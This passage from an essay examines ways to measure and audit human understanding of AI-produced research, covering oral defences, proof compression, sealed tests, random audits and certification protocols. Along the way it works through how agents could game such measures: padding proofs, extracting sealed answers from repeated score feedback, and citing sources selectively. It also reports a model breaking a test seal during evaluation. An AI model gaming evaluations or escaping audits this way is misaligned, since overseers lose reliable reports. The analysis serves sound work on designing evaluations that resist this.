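An obvious weakness of the labelling rule is that authors have a reason to label their work as understood. Heidari and Mohseni argue that this claim is easier to test than a statement about how somebody used AI, since a colleague can ask the author to explain the result. That is true, but the test only happens if somebody asks. The label is also either yes or no, while Heidari and Mohseni describe understanding as a matter of degree, so two honest authors with the same grasp of a proof could label it differently.

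Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the original wording of their paper's central definition, and that she adopted it with minor changes. By the paper's standard, this is acceptable if the authors can defend the definition without Claude, but a reader can't tell from the definition alone whether they can.

### Candidate measures

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so any measure of it is also a proxy. The possible measures differ in what people must trust to use them and in how easily an agent or an author could raise the scores without increasing understanding.

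| Measure | What one observes | Who can audit it | Cheapest way to raise it without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated explanations | How good readers think an explanation is | Anyone can recount the ratings, but not what the readers learned | Write fluently and leave out the difficulties |
| Questions about changed conditions | Whether answers stay correct when an assumption changes | Anyone who can run the experiment or check the calculation | Compute every answer afresh, or learn which answer is usually right |
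| Prediction of new cases | Whether dated forecasts come true | Anyone with the forecasts and the outcomes | Fit a statistical pattern |
| Compression | How far a proof avoids repeating itself | Anyone who can compile the proof | Run a program that finds repeated steps |
| Reuse by others | Whether later work builds on the result | Anyone who can read the later work | Arrange citations, or use the result without its argument |
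| Defence without AI | Whether a person can answer unfamiliar questions | The examiners, and anyone with a recording | Rehearse the likely questions, or choose lenient examiners |

Only the last of these measures directly tests whether people could continue the research without the agent. The others can all be high in a field where people have lost that ability.

### Explanations that readers like

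The simplest measure is to ask readers how good an explanation is, or to have a program estimate what they would say. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied a public ranking of systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and explain each answer by picking out the sentences that support it. The ranking compares those sentences with the ones human annotators chose. Schuff and colleagues asked people recruited online to rate ten of the systems, and found that the automatic scores correlated poorly with these ratings. The scores also became less informative the more researchers used them, which they attribute to Goodhart's law.

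Replacing the automatic scores with human ratings would solve only part of the problem. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred one of two decision-support systems and rated it more helpful, but made significantly better decisions with the other. In another experiment, people without scientific training read either easy or difficult scientific arguments. Those who read the easy ones were more convinced and underestimated the limits of their knowledge.

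This is one way a fluent explanation can create an illusion of understanding, in which people think they understand more than they do. As Heidari and Mohseni note, Messeri and Crockett warned in 2024 that AI could produce such illusions in scientific research. Suppose an agent explains the sum of odd numbers by saying that odd numbers grow steadily and squares grow in a balanced way, so the two keep pace. A reader might find this satisfying, but it wouldn't help them find the sum of even numbers. Asking the reader for that sum would reveal a problem that a rating would not.

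Ratings also depend on who gives them. Schuff and colleagues argue that somebody always explains something to somebody, so an explanation that suits a developer may be useless to a patient. They also recommend separating different kinds of quality. If a new system gave the same answers as the old one by a different method, the old explanation would be just as plausible to users but would no longer describe how the system worked. This matters a great deal for a claim about how an agent chose which experiments to report, but little for a theorem, because a good explanation of why a theorem is true need not describe how anyone found it.

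### Changed conditions and new cases

A more demanding test is to change something about the result and ask what would happen. If a coating improves a catalyst because it keeps water off the surface, the coating should make no difference in a completely dry solvent, and a laboratory can test that. In mathematics, an examiner can remove one assumption from a theorem and ask whether the conclusion still holds. If it doesn't, a single counterexample proves this, and others can check the counterexample without trusting whoever supplied it.

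However, correct answers don't always come from understanding. Suppose the question is what the first *n* odd numbers add up to, starting from 3 instead of 1. Somebody with the picture of dots in mind will see a square with one dot missing and answer (*n* + 1)² − 1. An agent can add up a few cases, get 3, 8, 15 and 24, and find a formula that fits. Both answers are right, and the agent's approach will work for many similar questions. Asking for the reason would distinguish the two, but someone would have to judge the reason, which brings back the difficulties of rated explanations.

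The mix of questions also affects the score. Mathematicians usually try not to state assumptions they don't need, so removing one often makes a theorem false. If the theorem fails in nine out of ten questions, an agent that always says it fails will score 90 per cent. Using equal numbers of true and false cases would reduce that agent's score to 50 per cent, and requiring a counterexample would reduce it further.

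Predictions about new cases can be checked against what happens, and anyone can recalculate the score if the forecasts are dated and the outcomes are public. But good predictions can come from a pattern that nobody can explain, as with the medical records in which colonoscopies helped to predict strokes. Accuracy also doesn't always identify the better theory. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, notes that rival models of the planets accounted for the available observations about as well as Kepler's did. Newton gave a further reason to prefer Kepler's laws by showing how forces directed towards a centre could produce them, but a score for fitting the observations would have captured almost none of that advance.

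### A test that works on people

Examiners can ask only a small sample of the possible questions, and they rely on what they know about how people go wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can make a good human exam a bad test of a model. A person who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

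Mancoridis and colleagues write *X* for the set of texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each text as a valid or an invalid use of the concept, and *f*\* is the correct one. Let *F*h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set *S* of texts such that any *f* in *F*h that agrees with *f*\* on *S* agrees with it everywhere. A person who labels every text in *S* correctly therefore understands the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but not on all of *X*. This can happen when models have interpretations that no person would have.

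A small example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions cover everything worth asking about a concept, and people who misunderstand it do so in one of three known ways. Two well-chosen questions could expose all three, so a person who answers both correctly would also get the other eight right. If a model could give any pattern of answers, there would be 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible patterns. Two correct answers would leave 256 of them, only one of which is right on all ten questions. Real models are less arbitrary than that, but nobody has a reliable list of the ways they go wrong.

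Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and just as often when asked to edit one. When asked to classify examples, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, which the paper reports as 55 per cent because it uses a scale where 100 per cent means guessing. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

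The models in this experiment, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about the agents now doing research. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. Using a definition as the keystone is a weaker point, because many students can recite a definition and still fail to apply it. Some of the gap might therefore also appear in people, and researchers would have to give people the same tasks to show how much of it is peculiar to models.

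This is a reason for research assessments to test people with exams designed for people. An oral exam may be a valid test of an author but a poor test of the agent that helped the author, even if both give the same answers. It is not a valid test of the author if the agent supplies the author's answers.

### Repetition in formal proofs

Compression seems promising because someone who understands an argument can often state it more briefly. In Lean, one can prove an intermediate claim once, name it, and reuse it. Logicians call this a cut. Removing a cut means copying the claim's proof into every place that uses the claim. A theorem from the 1930s guarantees that one can remove every cut from a proof in standard logical systems. Aryal uses the cut-free version as a baseline, so each proof is compared mainly with itself.

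A named claim shortens the proof only if the proof uses it often enough. If its own proof takes *s* steps and the larger proof uses it *u* times, naming it saves space when

(*u* − 1)*s* > *u* + 1.

With *s* = 20 and *u* = 3, it saves 36 steps. A claim that the proof uses only once always adds 2.

Now let *S* be the size of the cut-free proof. Let *A* be its size with the most useful of the claims that the author named, and *G* its size after a program has named any repeated piece that is worth naming. Aryal defines the realised share of compression for a collection of proofs as

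Σ log₂(*S*/*A*) / Σ log₂(*S*/*G*).

If a single proof shrank from 1,000 steps to 800 with the author's named claims and to 500 with the program's, the share would be 0.32/1, or 32 per cent.

Aryal compiled a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. He compared about 26,000 of their proofs with about 143,000 from mathlib, the main library of human-written mathematics in Lean. He also included two human research projects and an AI-written proof about packing spheres.

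| Collection | Share realised, all proofs | Share realised, proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI's library | 31% | 55% |
| Sphere packing, written by AI | 14% | 33% |

Automation here means commands that make Lean work out routine steps itself. These steps are very repetitive, and authors can't name pieces inside them, which unfairly lowers the share for proofs that use many such commands. The difference between AI and human proofs is smaller without them but doesn't disappear. Mathlib is also an unusually demanding standard because reviewers polish its proofs before accepting them, so the human research projects are probably the fairer comparison.

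In the averages behind the 31 per cent, the authors' best named claims shorten a mathlib proof by about 2.0 per cent, and the program could shorten it by about 2.7 per cent. For an OpenAI proof, the figures are about 2.4 and 7.7 per cent. OpenAI's model therefore saves slightly more space with its best named claims than human authors do, but it leaves far more repetition. For most proofs in either library, the possible saving is small.

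Aryal also reports that 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent of mathlib's. Much of this gap arises because 47 per cent of OpenAI's proofs contain such claims and only 17 per cent of mathlib's do. Among the proofs that contain any, the figures are about 85 and 76 per cent, so the gap is weaker evidence of padding than it may seem. A claim that a proof uses only once can also help the reader by dividing a long argument into stages, but a measure that rewards brevity would penalise it.

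The program's main limitation is that it recognises only identical repeats. Mathematicians usually state a useful lemma in general terms and apply it to several different cases, which this measure can't detect. Noticing that two dissimilar arguments are cases of one idea would not count, although that is much closer to what people mean by understanding. Aryal says that his figures describe the proofs, not the worth of the mathematics.

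The measure is unusually easy to audit. Aryal has published the code and results, and he checked the measurements against theorems they must obey. One check failed for more than half of the mathlib proofs it applied to, which led him to two errors in his program. Claude Code wrote the program at his direction, so a check that didn't depend on reading every line was especially useful.

But developers already use related quantities as targets. Aryal lists several systems that shorten or reorganise proofs, including ProofOptimizer, which more than halves the length of AI-written proofs on competition problems. If a developer rewarded the realised share, the agent could raise it by running a program that finds repeated steps and names them. It could also make the proof worse by adding a long, unnecessary argument, repeating it and naming it. If this added 1 bit, in the units of the logarithms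 above, to both the compression the proof achieves and the compression available, the share for a typical OpenAI proof would rise from 0.035/0.115 to 1.035/1.115, or from about 30 to 93 per cent.

### Use in later work

If other people use an idea in their own work, at least some of them have probably understood it. Gamburd describes a related test from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who observed in August 2026 that AI's successes in mathematics were mostly counterexamples, found by trying paths that people would have thought unlikely to succeed. Gowers would be more impressed by proofs whose methods are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. Other mathematicians can learn a method that seems natural and apply it elsewhere.

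People can use a result without understanding it, and fifty papers might rely on the Riemann hypothesis in this way. One paper that adapted a technique from its proof would be better evidence of understanding. The dependence rule would help to distinguish these cases, because each of the fifty would have to include a declaration that it relies on a finding that is not yet understood.

Heidari and Mohseni would go further and have authors separate their references into core ones, which they have read and understood, and skimmed ones, which they have only consulted. Counting core references would measure reuse better than counting all citations. It would also give authors who want to help a colleague a reason to mark that colleague's paper as core, and an agent could mark everything it cites as core. To check a label, somebody would have to ask the citing authors about the paper.

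Reuse is slow to appear, and its absence is hard to interpret. A method may go unused because nobody can follow it or because few people work on the subject. Reuse is also harder to interpret if AI agents routinely take methods from one another's proofs, since the methods could then spread widely through the literature without any person learning them.

### Answering for the work without AI

Heidari and Mohseni put most weight on whether people can defend their work without AI. Nobody can see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before or after consulting a model, but colleagues can ask the researcher to defend it. Universities and journals already do this in examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers. For doctoral students, they recommend oral defences of methods, live analyses and critiques of unfamiliar papers. Together these cover all three dimensions of understanding,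 because students have to explain their work, do some of it unaided and find fault with somebody else's.

Tao similarly proposes that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk on a result. A prepared talk is weaker evidence of understanding than answers to unfamiliar questions, because an agent can write the talk and the author can memorise it. An author might also rehearse answers to a hundred likely questions, but preparing for every question an expert could ask eventually becomes a way of learning the subject, which is what the examination is meant to encourage. Choosing lenient examiners or getting help through a hidden earpiece would take less effort.

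This measure takes more time than the others. OpenAI's October release contains 372 families of results. If two examiners spent an hour on each family, they would need 744 hours between them, or more than 18 weeks of 40 hours. They would also have to read the proofs first, which would make the total many times higher. A defence also tests one person on one day. An author who is nervous or speaking a second language may do worse than somebody who understands less. If the only person who passed then left the field, the community would lose its understanding of the result.

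Heidari and Mohseni suggest a measure that would detect such a loss. They want universities to judge senior researchers partly by what their former students go on to do independently, rather than by the papers they wrote with them, which AI makes easy to multiply. This would measure whether understanding passes from one generation to the next, but the evidence takes years to arrive, and successful supervisors may attract better students to begin with.

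### Paying for explanations

Mathematicians have had little reason to spend time on any of this. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes an unwritten rule that definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to those who proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Bessis says mathematicians often complain about this in private and insist that teaching improves their own understanding.

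Several people have therefore looked for ways to reward the missing work. *Plausibly Factoring Conjectures* describes Demski's earlier proposal for a market in a currency called MathBucks, which would pay mathematicians for intermediate explanations as well as proofs. It also reports an objection to the simpler idea of offering a huge prize for solving a problem. Only the person who completed the solution would collect it, so nobody would have a reason to publish the difficult intermediate steps.

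Paying for explanations would avoid that problem but would require somebody to judge them. Two people might explain the same step differently, and each explanation might help different readers. Judges would also have to decide whether the step needed explaining. An author could publish a needlessly obscure proof in order to sell the clarifications, much as people in the cobra story bred the snakes they were paid to kill.

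A funder could instead pay according to how much readers improve on questions the explainer has not seen. Other people could inspect the questions afterwards and repeat the test with new readers, so nobody would have to rely on a judge's general impression. But it may be hard to find anyone who can write good questions about a proof that nobody yet understands.

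## Can a measure be both auditable and hard to game

Paying people for explanations that help readers answer unseen questions works only if the questions stay secret until the test. But outsiders can check the result only if they eventually see those questions. Any measure of understanding faces a similar conflict, which follows from four premises:

- Outsiders can audit a measure only if it follows an explicit rule.
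- Agents can read an explicit rule.
- An agent optimised on a rule it can read finds the cheapest way to pass.
- Imitating understanding is cheaper than acquiring it.

If all four premises are true, an auditable measure of understanding rewards imitation. The same argument applies to the claim count if getting a false claim past the verifier takes less effort than finding a true one. But each premise is open to a serious objection, and each objection suggests a different way to design a measure.

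### Whether an audit needs an explicit rule

Rasheed and colleagues call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than the agent spent on generating them. The reviewers may use only the agent's output, the sources it cites, and a structured record that links each claim to its evidence. The definition comes with four measures:

- Coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
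- Soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Anyone with the record can recalculate the first three if there is an agreed test of whether a source supports or contradicts a statement. But an agent that copied sentences from its sources would score 100 per cent for coverage and soundness without finding anything new. It could also avoid contradictions by choosing sources that agree. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim. An agent could lower that count by leaving steps out.

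The best objection to the premise is that people already audit judgements that follow no written rule. A second panel of experts can judge the same papers without knowing what the first panel decided, and anyone can calculate how often the two panels agree. This requires an explicit rule for selecting the papers, but not for judging them. The expert rechecks of AI reviewers that Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend would work similarly.

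Expert judgement helps to some extent because it makes the rule harder to read. But an agent trained on thousands of past verdicts could learn what a panel likes, even if the panel has never put it into words. Expert judgement also makes the audit slower and more expensive, and an outsider who distrusts both panels would have to pay for a third.

### Public rules and sealed items

In a sealed test, such as an ordinary exam, the rule is public but the items it applies to stay secret. This separation seemed to help in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, whose agents knew which score to improve but couldn't reach the test data. But every score an agent receives reveals something about the sealed items.

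Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports exactly how many answers are right. An agent that knows nothing about the subject can guess every answer, then change one at a time and keep the changes that raise the score. After about 1,000 submissions it has every answer.

Random guesses give it useful information sooner. A random set of answers gets 500 right on average, and is typically about 13 above or below that. If the agent reverses every set that scored below 500, each set is right on any given question about 51.3 per cent of the time. A majority vote over many such sets adds up these small advantages. With *n* questions and *k* submissions, the expected share of right answers is roughly

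Φ(√(2*k*/π*n*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The agent would score about 60 per cent after 100 submissions and 79 per cent after 1,000. On new questions it would still score 50 per cent.

Two approaches from 2015 limit this leakage. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues devised a reusable test set that an analyst consults through a program. The program compares the result on the analyst's own data with the result on the sealed data, and reveals the sealed result, with noise added, only if the two differ noticeably. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for competition leaderboards. It reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a margin of 3 percentage points on the 1,000 questions, changing a single answer would reveal nothing, because it moves the score by only 0.1 points. But a real improvement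 of 2 points would also go unreported.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, tested such defences against an attacker that saw only the released scores and made 8,000 queries about a panel of 200 items. With exact scores, the attacker's apparent progress exceeded its real progress by 3.24, about twice the 1.64 that their theory allows for a panel that has not leaked. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the excess to 1.37. The Ladder, rounded scores and a single final score each reduced it to zero. The attack succeeded in all 20 repetitions when the panel had 800 items or fewer, and in none when it had 3,200 or more.

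*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a research agent two separate signals. The idea comes from fuzz testing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of altered inputs to other software to try to make it crash. Crashes are rare, so the fuzzer guides its search by how much of the software's code each input reaches, but only an actual fault counts as a bug. Similarly, a research agent could freely optimise an easily computed signal of progress, while a protected validator decided what counted as a discovery. The validator would return only a verdict, which reveals less than a score, though the number of submissions would still matter.

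### Paying for progress on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta's main proposal, from June 2026, is a reward for agents that learn to predict data. A model that predicts well can also compress, because likely outcomes need shorter codes. An outcome to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one to which it gave a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits. The average cost on a fixed set of sealed data is the audit loss, and the agent earns whatever reduction it achieves. If *L**t* is the loss after step *t*, the reward for that step is

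*r**t* = *L**t*−1 − *L**t*.

The sum of the rewards over *T* steps includes each intermediate loss once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave *L*0 − *L**T*. The total reward therefore equals the real improvement from the first model to the last, whatever the agent did in between.

A real audit has a limited number of items, so the measured loss can differ from the loss on all the data the items represent. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could become. Only the first and last models affect the total, and each can be off by at most Δ, so the reward can exceed the real improvement by at most 2Δ. If there are *N* possible models, *n* audit items and losses between 0 and *R*, then with probability 1 − *δ*

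Δ ≤ *R*√(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / 2*n*).

With 10,000 items, losses between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, 2Δ is at most 0.046 for 1,000 possible models and at most 0.059 for a million.

Each assumption behind the guarantee is essential. The reward has to be signed, so that the agent loses reward when its performance drops. Otherwise a model could alternate between losses of 0.5 and 0.6, collect 0.1 each time it relearned what it had forgotten, and accumulate a reward of 10 in 100 cycles without improving. In Mittal and Gupta's experiment, a reward that ignored such drops reached 1.42 while real performance fell slightly. The audit must also stay the same throughout. When Mittal and Gupta scored agents on data the agents had selected, measured progress was about 40 times the progress measured on the sealed audit.

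The limit on the number of possible models is harder to meet. In the example with 10,000 items, the formula stops guaranteeing anything once a model has about 7,200 freely adjustable bits, which is less than a kilobyte. Language models have billions of parameters. Their real deviation may be far below what the formula allows, but showing that would require another method. Mittal and Gupta also trained a model directly on a reused panel of 24 items, and its performance rose by 2.39 on the panel but fell by 1.50 on fresh data.

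The theorem also assumes that the seal holds, but an agent with powerful tools may break it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did during METR's testing. Even if the seal holds, the theorem guarantees only better predictions on the audit data, which Mittal and Gupta acknowledge may omit things people care about.

The signed reward could still improve a claim count. If a funder pays for each accepted claim and charges nothing for withdrawals, an agent could withdraw a claim, resubmit it slightly changed and be paid twice. Subtracting one for every withdrawal would remove that gain.

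### Secrecy and openness

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the system. Cryptographers therefore publish their designs and keep only the keys secret, much as a sealed test has a public rule and secret items. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how computer security as a whole came to favour openness. They accept that hiding a well-built system gives attackers extra work, but they object to relying on secrecy, because hiding a design doesn't remove its flaws and prevents outsiders from helping to find them.

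Security researchers have developed practices that could also suit verifiers of research claims. The US standards agency NIST requires public descriptions of the ciphers that compete to become standards, and invites anyone to attack them. Many companies pay people who report flaws. The finder usually tells the developer privately and publishes later, to allow time for repairs. A bounty for gaps in a proof checker would give people, and perhaps agents, a reason to report a gap instead of using it. As the security expert Bruce Schneier has pointed out, openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix the flaws that are reported.

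Measures are a harder case than ciphers. Hall and colleagues concede that publishing a metric can make it easier to game, and they know of no good analogue in security for a system that becomes less useful because people know how it works. One reason may be that changing the key can make a good cipher safe again, but changing a test's items doesn't fix its scoring rule. If the rule gives marks for mentioning limitations, an agent can mention some in every answer without having seen any of the items. Secrecy therefore protects the answers, but openness is better for finding faults in the rule.

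A sealed test can be made auditable after it has been taken. Before the test, the organisers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the items, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Afterwards they release the items, and outsiders can check the fingerprint and recalculate every score. The organisers then have to write new items for the next round, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for questions about a proof that few people understand.

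### Audits at random

An agent that knows the whole rule will still find cheating unprofitable if experts recheck enough of its claims and it can't predict which ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira compare such audits to quality control in factories, where nobody can inspect every item.

The number of audits needed follows from a short calculation. If a share *p* of an agent's accepted claims is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen claims are all right is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Suppose the auditors find no errors. At 95 per cent confidence, they can rule out any *p* for which such a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest remaining value satisfies (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so

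*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Auditors need about 300 checks without an error to show that at most 1 per cent of claims are wrong. If they find one error in 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. A sample of 300 is about as informative for a million claims as for ten thousand. At two hours each, the audits would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. Gusev and Bernal Neira want new audits whenever the models change, and each kind of claim would need its own sample.

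The calculation assumes that auditors notice every error they look at. If they catch only a third, about the best that human reviewers managed in controlled trials, 300 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take 900 clean audits. More thorough audits would catch more errors but take longer.

Random audits work well against errors with a common cause. If an auditor had picked ten of the 269 certificates from the Purdue runs at random and checked them against the missing conditions, the chance of finding at least one of the 81 faulty ones would have been about 97 per cent.

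### Penalties for an agent without a reputation

Audits deter cheating only if getting caught costs enough. Suppose a false claim earns *g* if it survives and costs *L* if an audit exposes it. If auditors check a share *q* of claims and notice a share *s* of the errors in them, cheating pays on average whenever

*L* < *g*(1 − *qs*)/*qs*.

If auditors check 3 per cent of claims and catch a third of the errors in them, the chance of catching any given error, *qs*, is 1 per cent, so the penalty has to be at least 99 times the gain.

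A scientist caught cheating may lose a career, which is probably worth more than that, but an AI agent has no career to lose. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that an agent's record can be measured directly, and that responsibility for acting on its work should stay with a person or an institution. But a bad record deters nobody if the developer can retire the agent and release the same model under another name, so new agents would need more frequent audits until they had built up their own records.

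The penalty can also fall on the developer. Suppose a funder rejects a whole batch of claims if an audit exposes one false claim in it. A developer that adds ten false claims to 100 sound ones has about a 90 per cent chance of keeping all 110, so it keeps an average of 99.5, slightly fewer than if it had added none. An honest developer with an error rate of 1 per cent would lose only about one batch in 100. But the margin is thin, and if auditors caught half as many errors, the developer would keep more claims on average by adding the false ones.

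Putting the penalty into an agent's training raises a different problem, because training reinforces whatever earned more reward, including errors that auditors tend to miss. The share *s* would then fall, and a penalty that was once large enough might become too small. Auditors would be more likely to notice these errors if they used methods that had played no part in the training.

### A purpose instead of a goal

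A developer can also stop rewarding the count. In an October 2026 account of their society of research agents, Asaria and colleagues advise giving agents "a purpose, not a goal". A goal directs an agent toward an outcome, such as a better score, while a purpose directs it toward a practice, such as advancing its field, so a narrower claim, a negative result and a reasoned decision to stop are all acceptable.

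Asaria and colleagues tested a group of agents on the Ramsey number R(5,5), the smallest number of people that guarantees five who all know one another or five who are all strangers. The best known bounds rely on computer searches, and the researchers asked for tighter bounds with proofs that people could check by hand. The agents found no such proof and didn't invent one. They reported the tightest bounds they could verify and where each manual method failed.

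This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single test. No other group received the same problem with a goal instead of a purpose, so the honest answer may be due more to the model or the problem than to the instructions. In the same society, an agent on another project found a different laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated markets in which a written code of conduct did not reliably reduce collusion, while enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs. A purpose that exists only in a prompt may be similarly weak.

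The society still selects its agents. Review panels decide which proposals receive computing time, and reputation depends on which projects succeed. Asaria and colleagues leave open whether a well-executed negative result should count as success. If it doesn't, agents have a reason to test only claims they expect to confirm. But if it does, an agent can test a hundred unpromising ideas and collect nearly a hundred negative results. Somebody would have to judge which ideas were worth testing, preferably before seeing the results.

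### When the cheapest way to pass is the real thing

The easiest way to pass Lean's proof checker is usually to prove the theorem, as long as somebody checks the formal statement and the assumptions. Nobody has an equally strict test of understanding, though an oral examination with unfamiliar questions is somewhat hard to pass without it.

Predicting unseen cases can fail as a measure, even though it looks like a good candidate. He and colleagues examined 31 runs on DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which agents experiment on simulated worlds to find the hidden law of motion. One agent had experimented only in conditions where a wrong law gives the same motion as the right one. Its law matched every unseen trajectory to within the noise, but the agent named the wrong force.

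DiscoverPhysics also grades a written explanation, which can expose such a mistake but requires a judge. If the test also included trajectories for which the rival laws make different predictions, the wrong law would fail without anyone reading the explanation. The test's designers would have to know the likely rivals in advance, which they do in a simulated world but often don't in real research.

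He and colleagues instead tried to improve the agent. After each experiment, they showed it how poorly its current law fit the data it had collected and which conditions it had already explored. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, an agent without this information scored 0.4 for its explanation, while an agent with it identified all three kinds and scored 1.0. They present this as one worked example, and it is better evidence of improved research than of a test that is harder to game.

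### The Discovery Certification Protocol

In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (September 2026), Ning, Zhong and colleagues accept that agents may read the scoring rule. Their Discovery Certification Protocol tests whether an agent could have reached the same score without doing the research. Before the run, the researchers register the task, model, tools, budget and statistical tests. The result then goes through up to three gates.

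Gate 1 establishes that the result is useful. The agent commits to its final result before anyone scores it on sealed data, and the improvement over a baseline must exceed a registered minimum even at the low end of the confidence interval.

Gate 2 tests whether the result was already within reach. Fresh agents with the same model and budget receive the starting information and every web page the original agent saw. They don't receive its notes or any new measurements. They may use any valid method, and if even one gets within a small margin of the original score, the claim fails. If none does in *n* attempts, the protocol limits the chance that a further attempt would succeed to

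1 − *α*^(1/*n*),

where 1 − *α* is the confidence level. This is the same bound as for random audits, here at 99 per cent confidence. With 96 attempts it gives 0.0468, just under the registered ceiling of 0.05.

Gate 3 is optional and tests whether the experimental results helped. Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point. In each pair, one agent receives true measurements and the other receives neutral messages without measurements. The benefit of the true measurements must exceed a set margin, and a separate check must show that the neutral messages don't distort performance.

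Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on two real datasets, Yacht (hull hydrodynamics) and Ionosphere (radar signals). In both, a prediction program had four settings that could be on or off, giving 16 combinations. The agent knew how well two of the combinations performed, could measure eight more and had to predict the other six. Its score depended on how accurately the completed table showed the effect of changing each setting.

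| | Yacht | Ionosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent's score | 0.768 | 0.655 |
| Score that would count as recovery | 0.718 | 0.605 |
| Best score in 96 attempts at gate 2 | 0.464 | 0.417 |
| Fresh continuations with true measurements that reached the level | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Fresh continuations without measurements that reached the level | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Both results passed the first two gates but were inconclusive at the third, because the measured benefit was too uncertain and the checks on the neutral messages were incomplete or unclear. Two more artificial tasks, tuning a database and choosing a recipe for a simulated catalyst, passed all three gates.

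The 96 failures are unsurprising, because the original agent put its eight measurements straight into its table and the fresh agents had to guess those values. The result shows only that the measurements were necessary for the model and budget tested, and a stronger model might recover the score without them. Even for the same model, if a route works 1 per cent of the time, 96 attempts would miss it in about 38 per cent of audits.

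The 9 successes in 30 trials on Yacht and 16 in 30 on Ionosphere instead show roughly how often the agent could match its original score if it started again. These continuations began before the agent had chosen any measurements, so they were close to full repeats of the original run. A funder who paid for the original score and expected the agent to match it next time would often be disappointed, even though the score was genuine.

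Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves and issued no formal certificate, which would require an independent authority. The audits cost only $54 for all 419 catalyst sessions because the tasks were small and a program could score the answers. At the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for each research question, the 96 attempts at gate 2 alone would cost $288,000.

Passing every gate would not show that anybody understood the result. The gates measure a score and the information needed to reach it, and any valid method with the same score counts equally. An agent with a table of accurate numbers and no idea why they are accurate could pass. The physics agent with the wrong force law could probably pass too, as long as the sealed cases came from the familiar conditions. Some work that greatly increases understanding would also fail. A clearer proof of a known theorem wouldn't raise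 the score at gate 1, and an explanation that a fresh agent could work out from the starting information would fail at gate 2.

### Waiting to see what lasts

For judgements like importance, which have no answer key, Gusev and Bernal Neira propose comparing reviewers' verdicts with later outcomes, such as whether other people used or replicated a result. The rule can be completely public, because an agent can't look up what other laboratories will find in three years and has little influence over their findings as long as the laboratories are independent of its developer.

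The main drawback is delay. If a field waits three years before it counts replications, and a developer replaces its model every six months, the count will describe a model six versions old. A funder can still use it to see which developers have been reliable, but not to choose among today's agents. The record will also be incomplete, because other researchers mostly replicate results they find interesting or suspicious. A result may have no replications only because nobody tried.

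A funder could hold back part of the payment until the outcome is known. A developer can't wait that long to reward agents in a training run that lasts a few weeks, which is one reason later outcomes are hard to optimise directly. The developer could instead train a model to predict which results will last and reward agents according to its predictions. The agents would then be optimising an immediate proxy again, and they might be able to read that proxy.

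Paying independent laboratories to replicate a random sample of accepted claims would shorten the wait and remove the bias towards interesting results. This would work best for computational research, because rerunning a program may take a day, while repeating an experiment that followed patients for two years takes at least two years.
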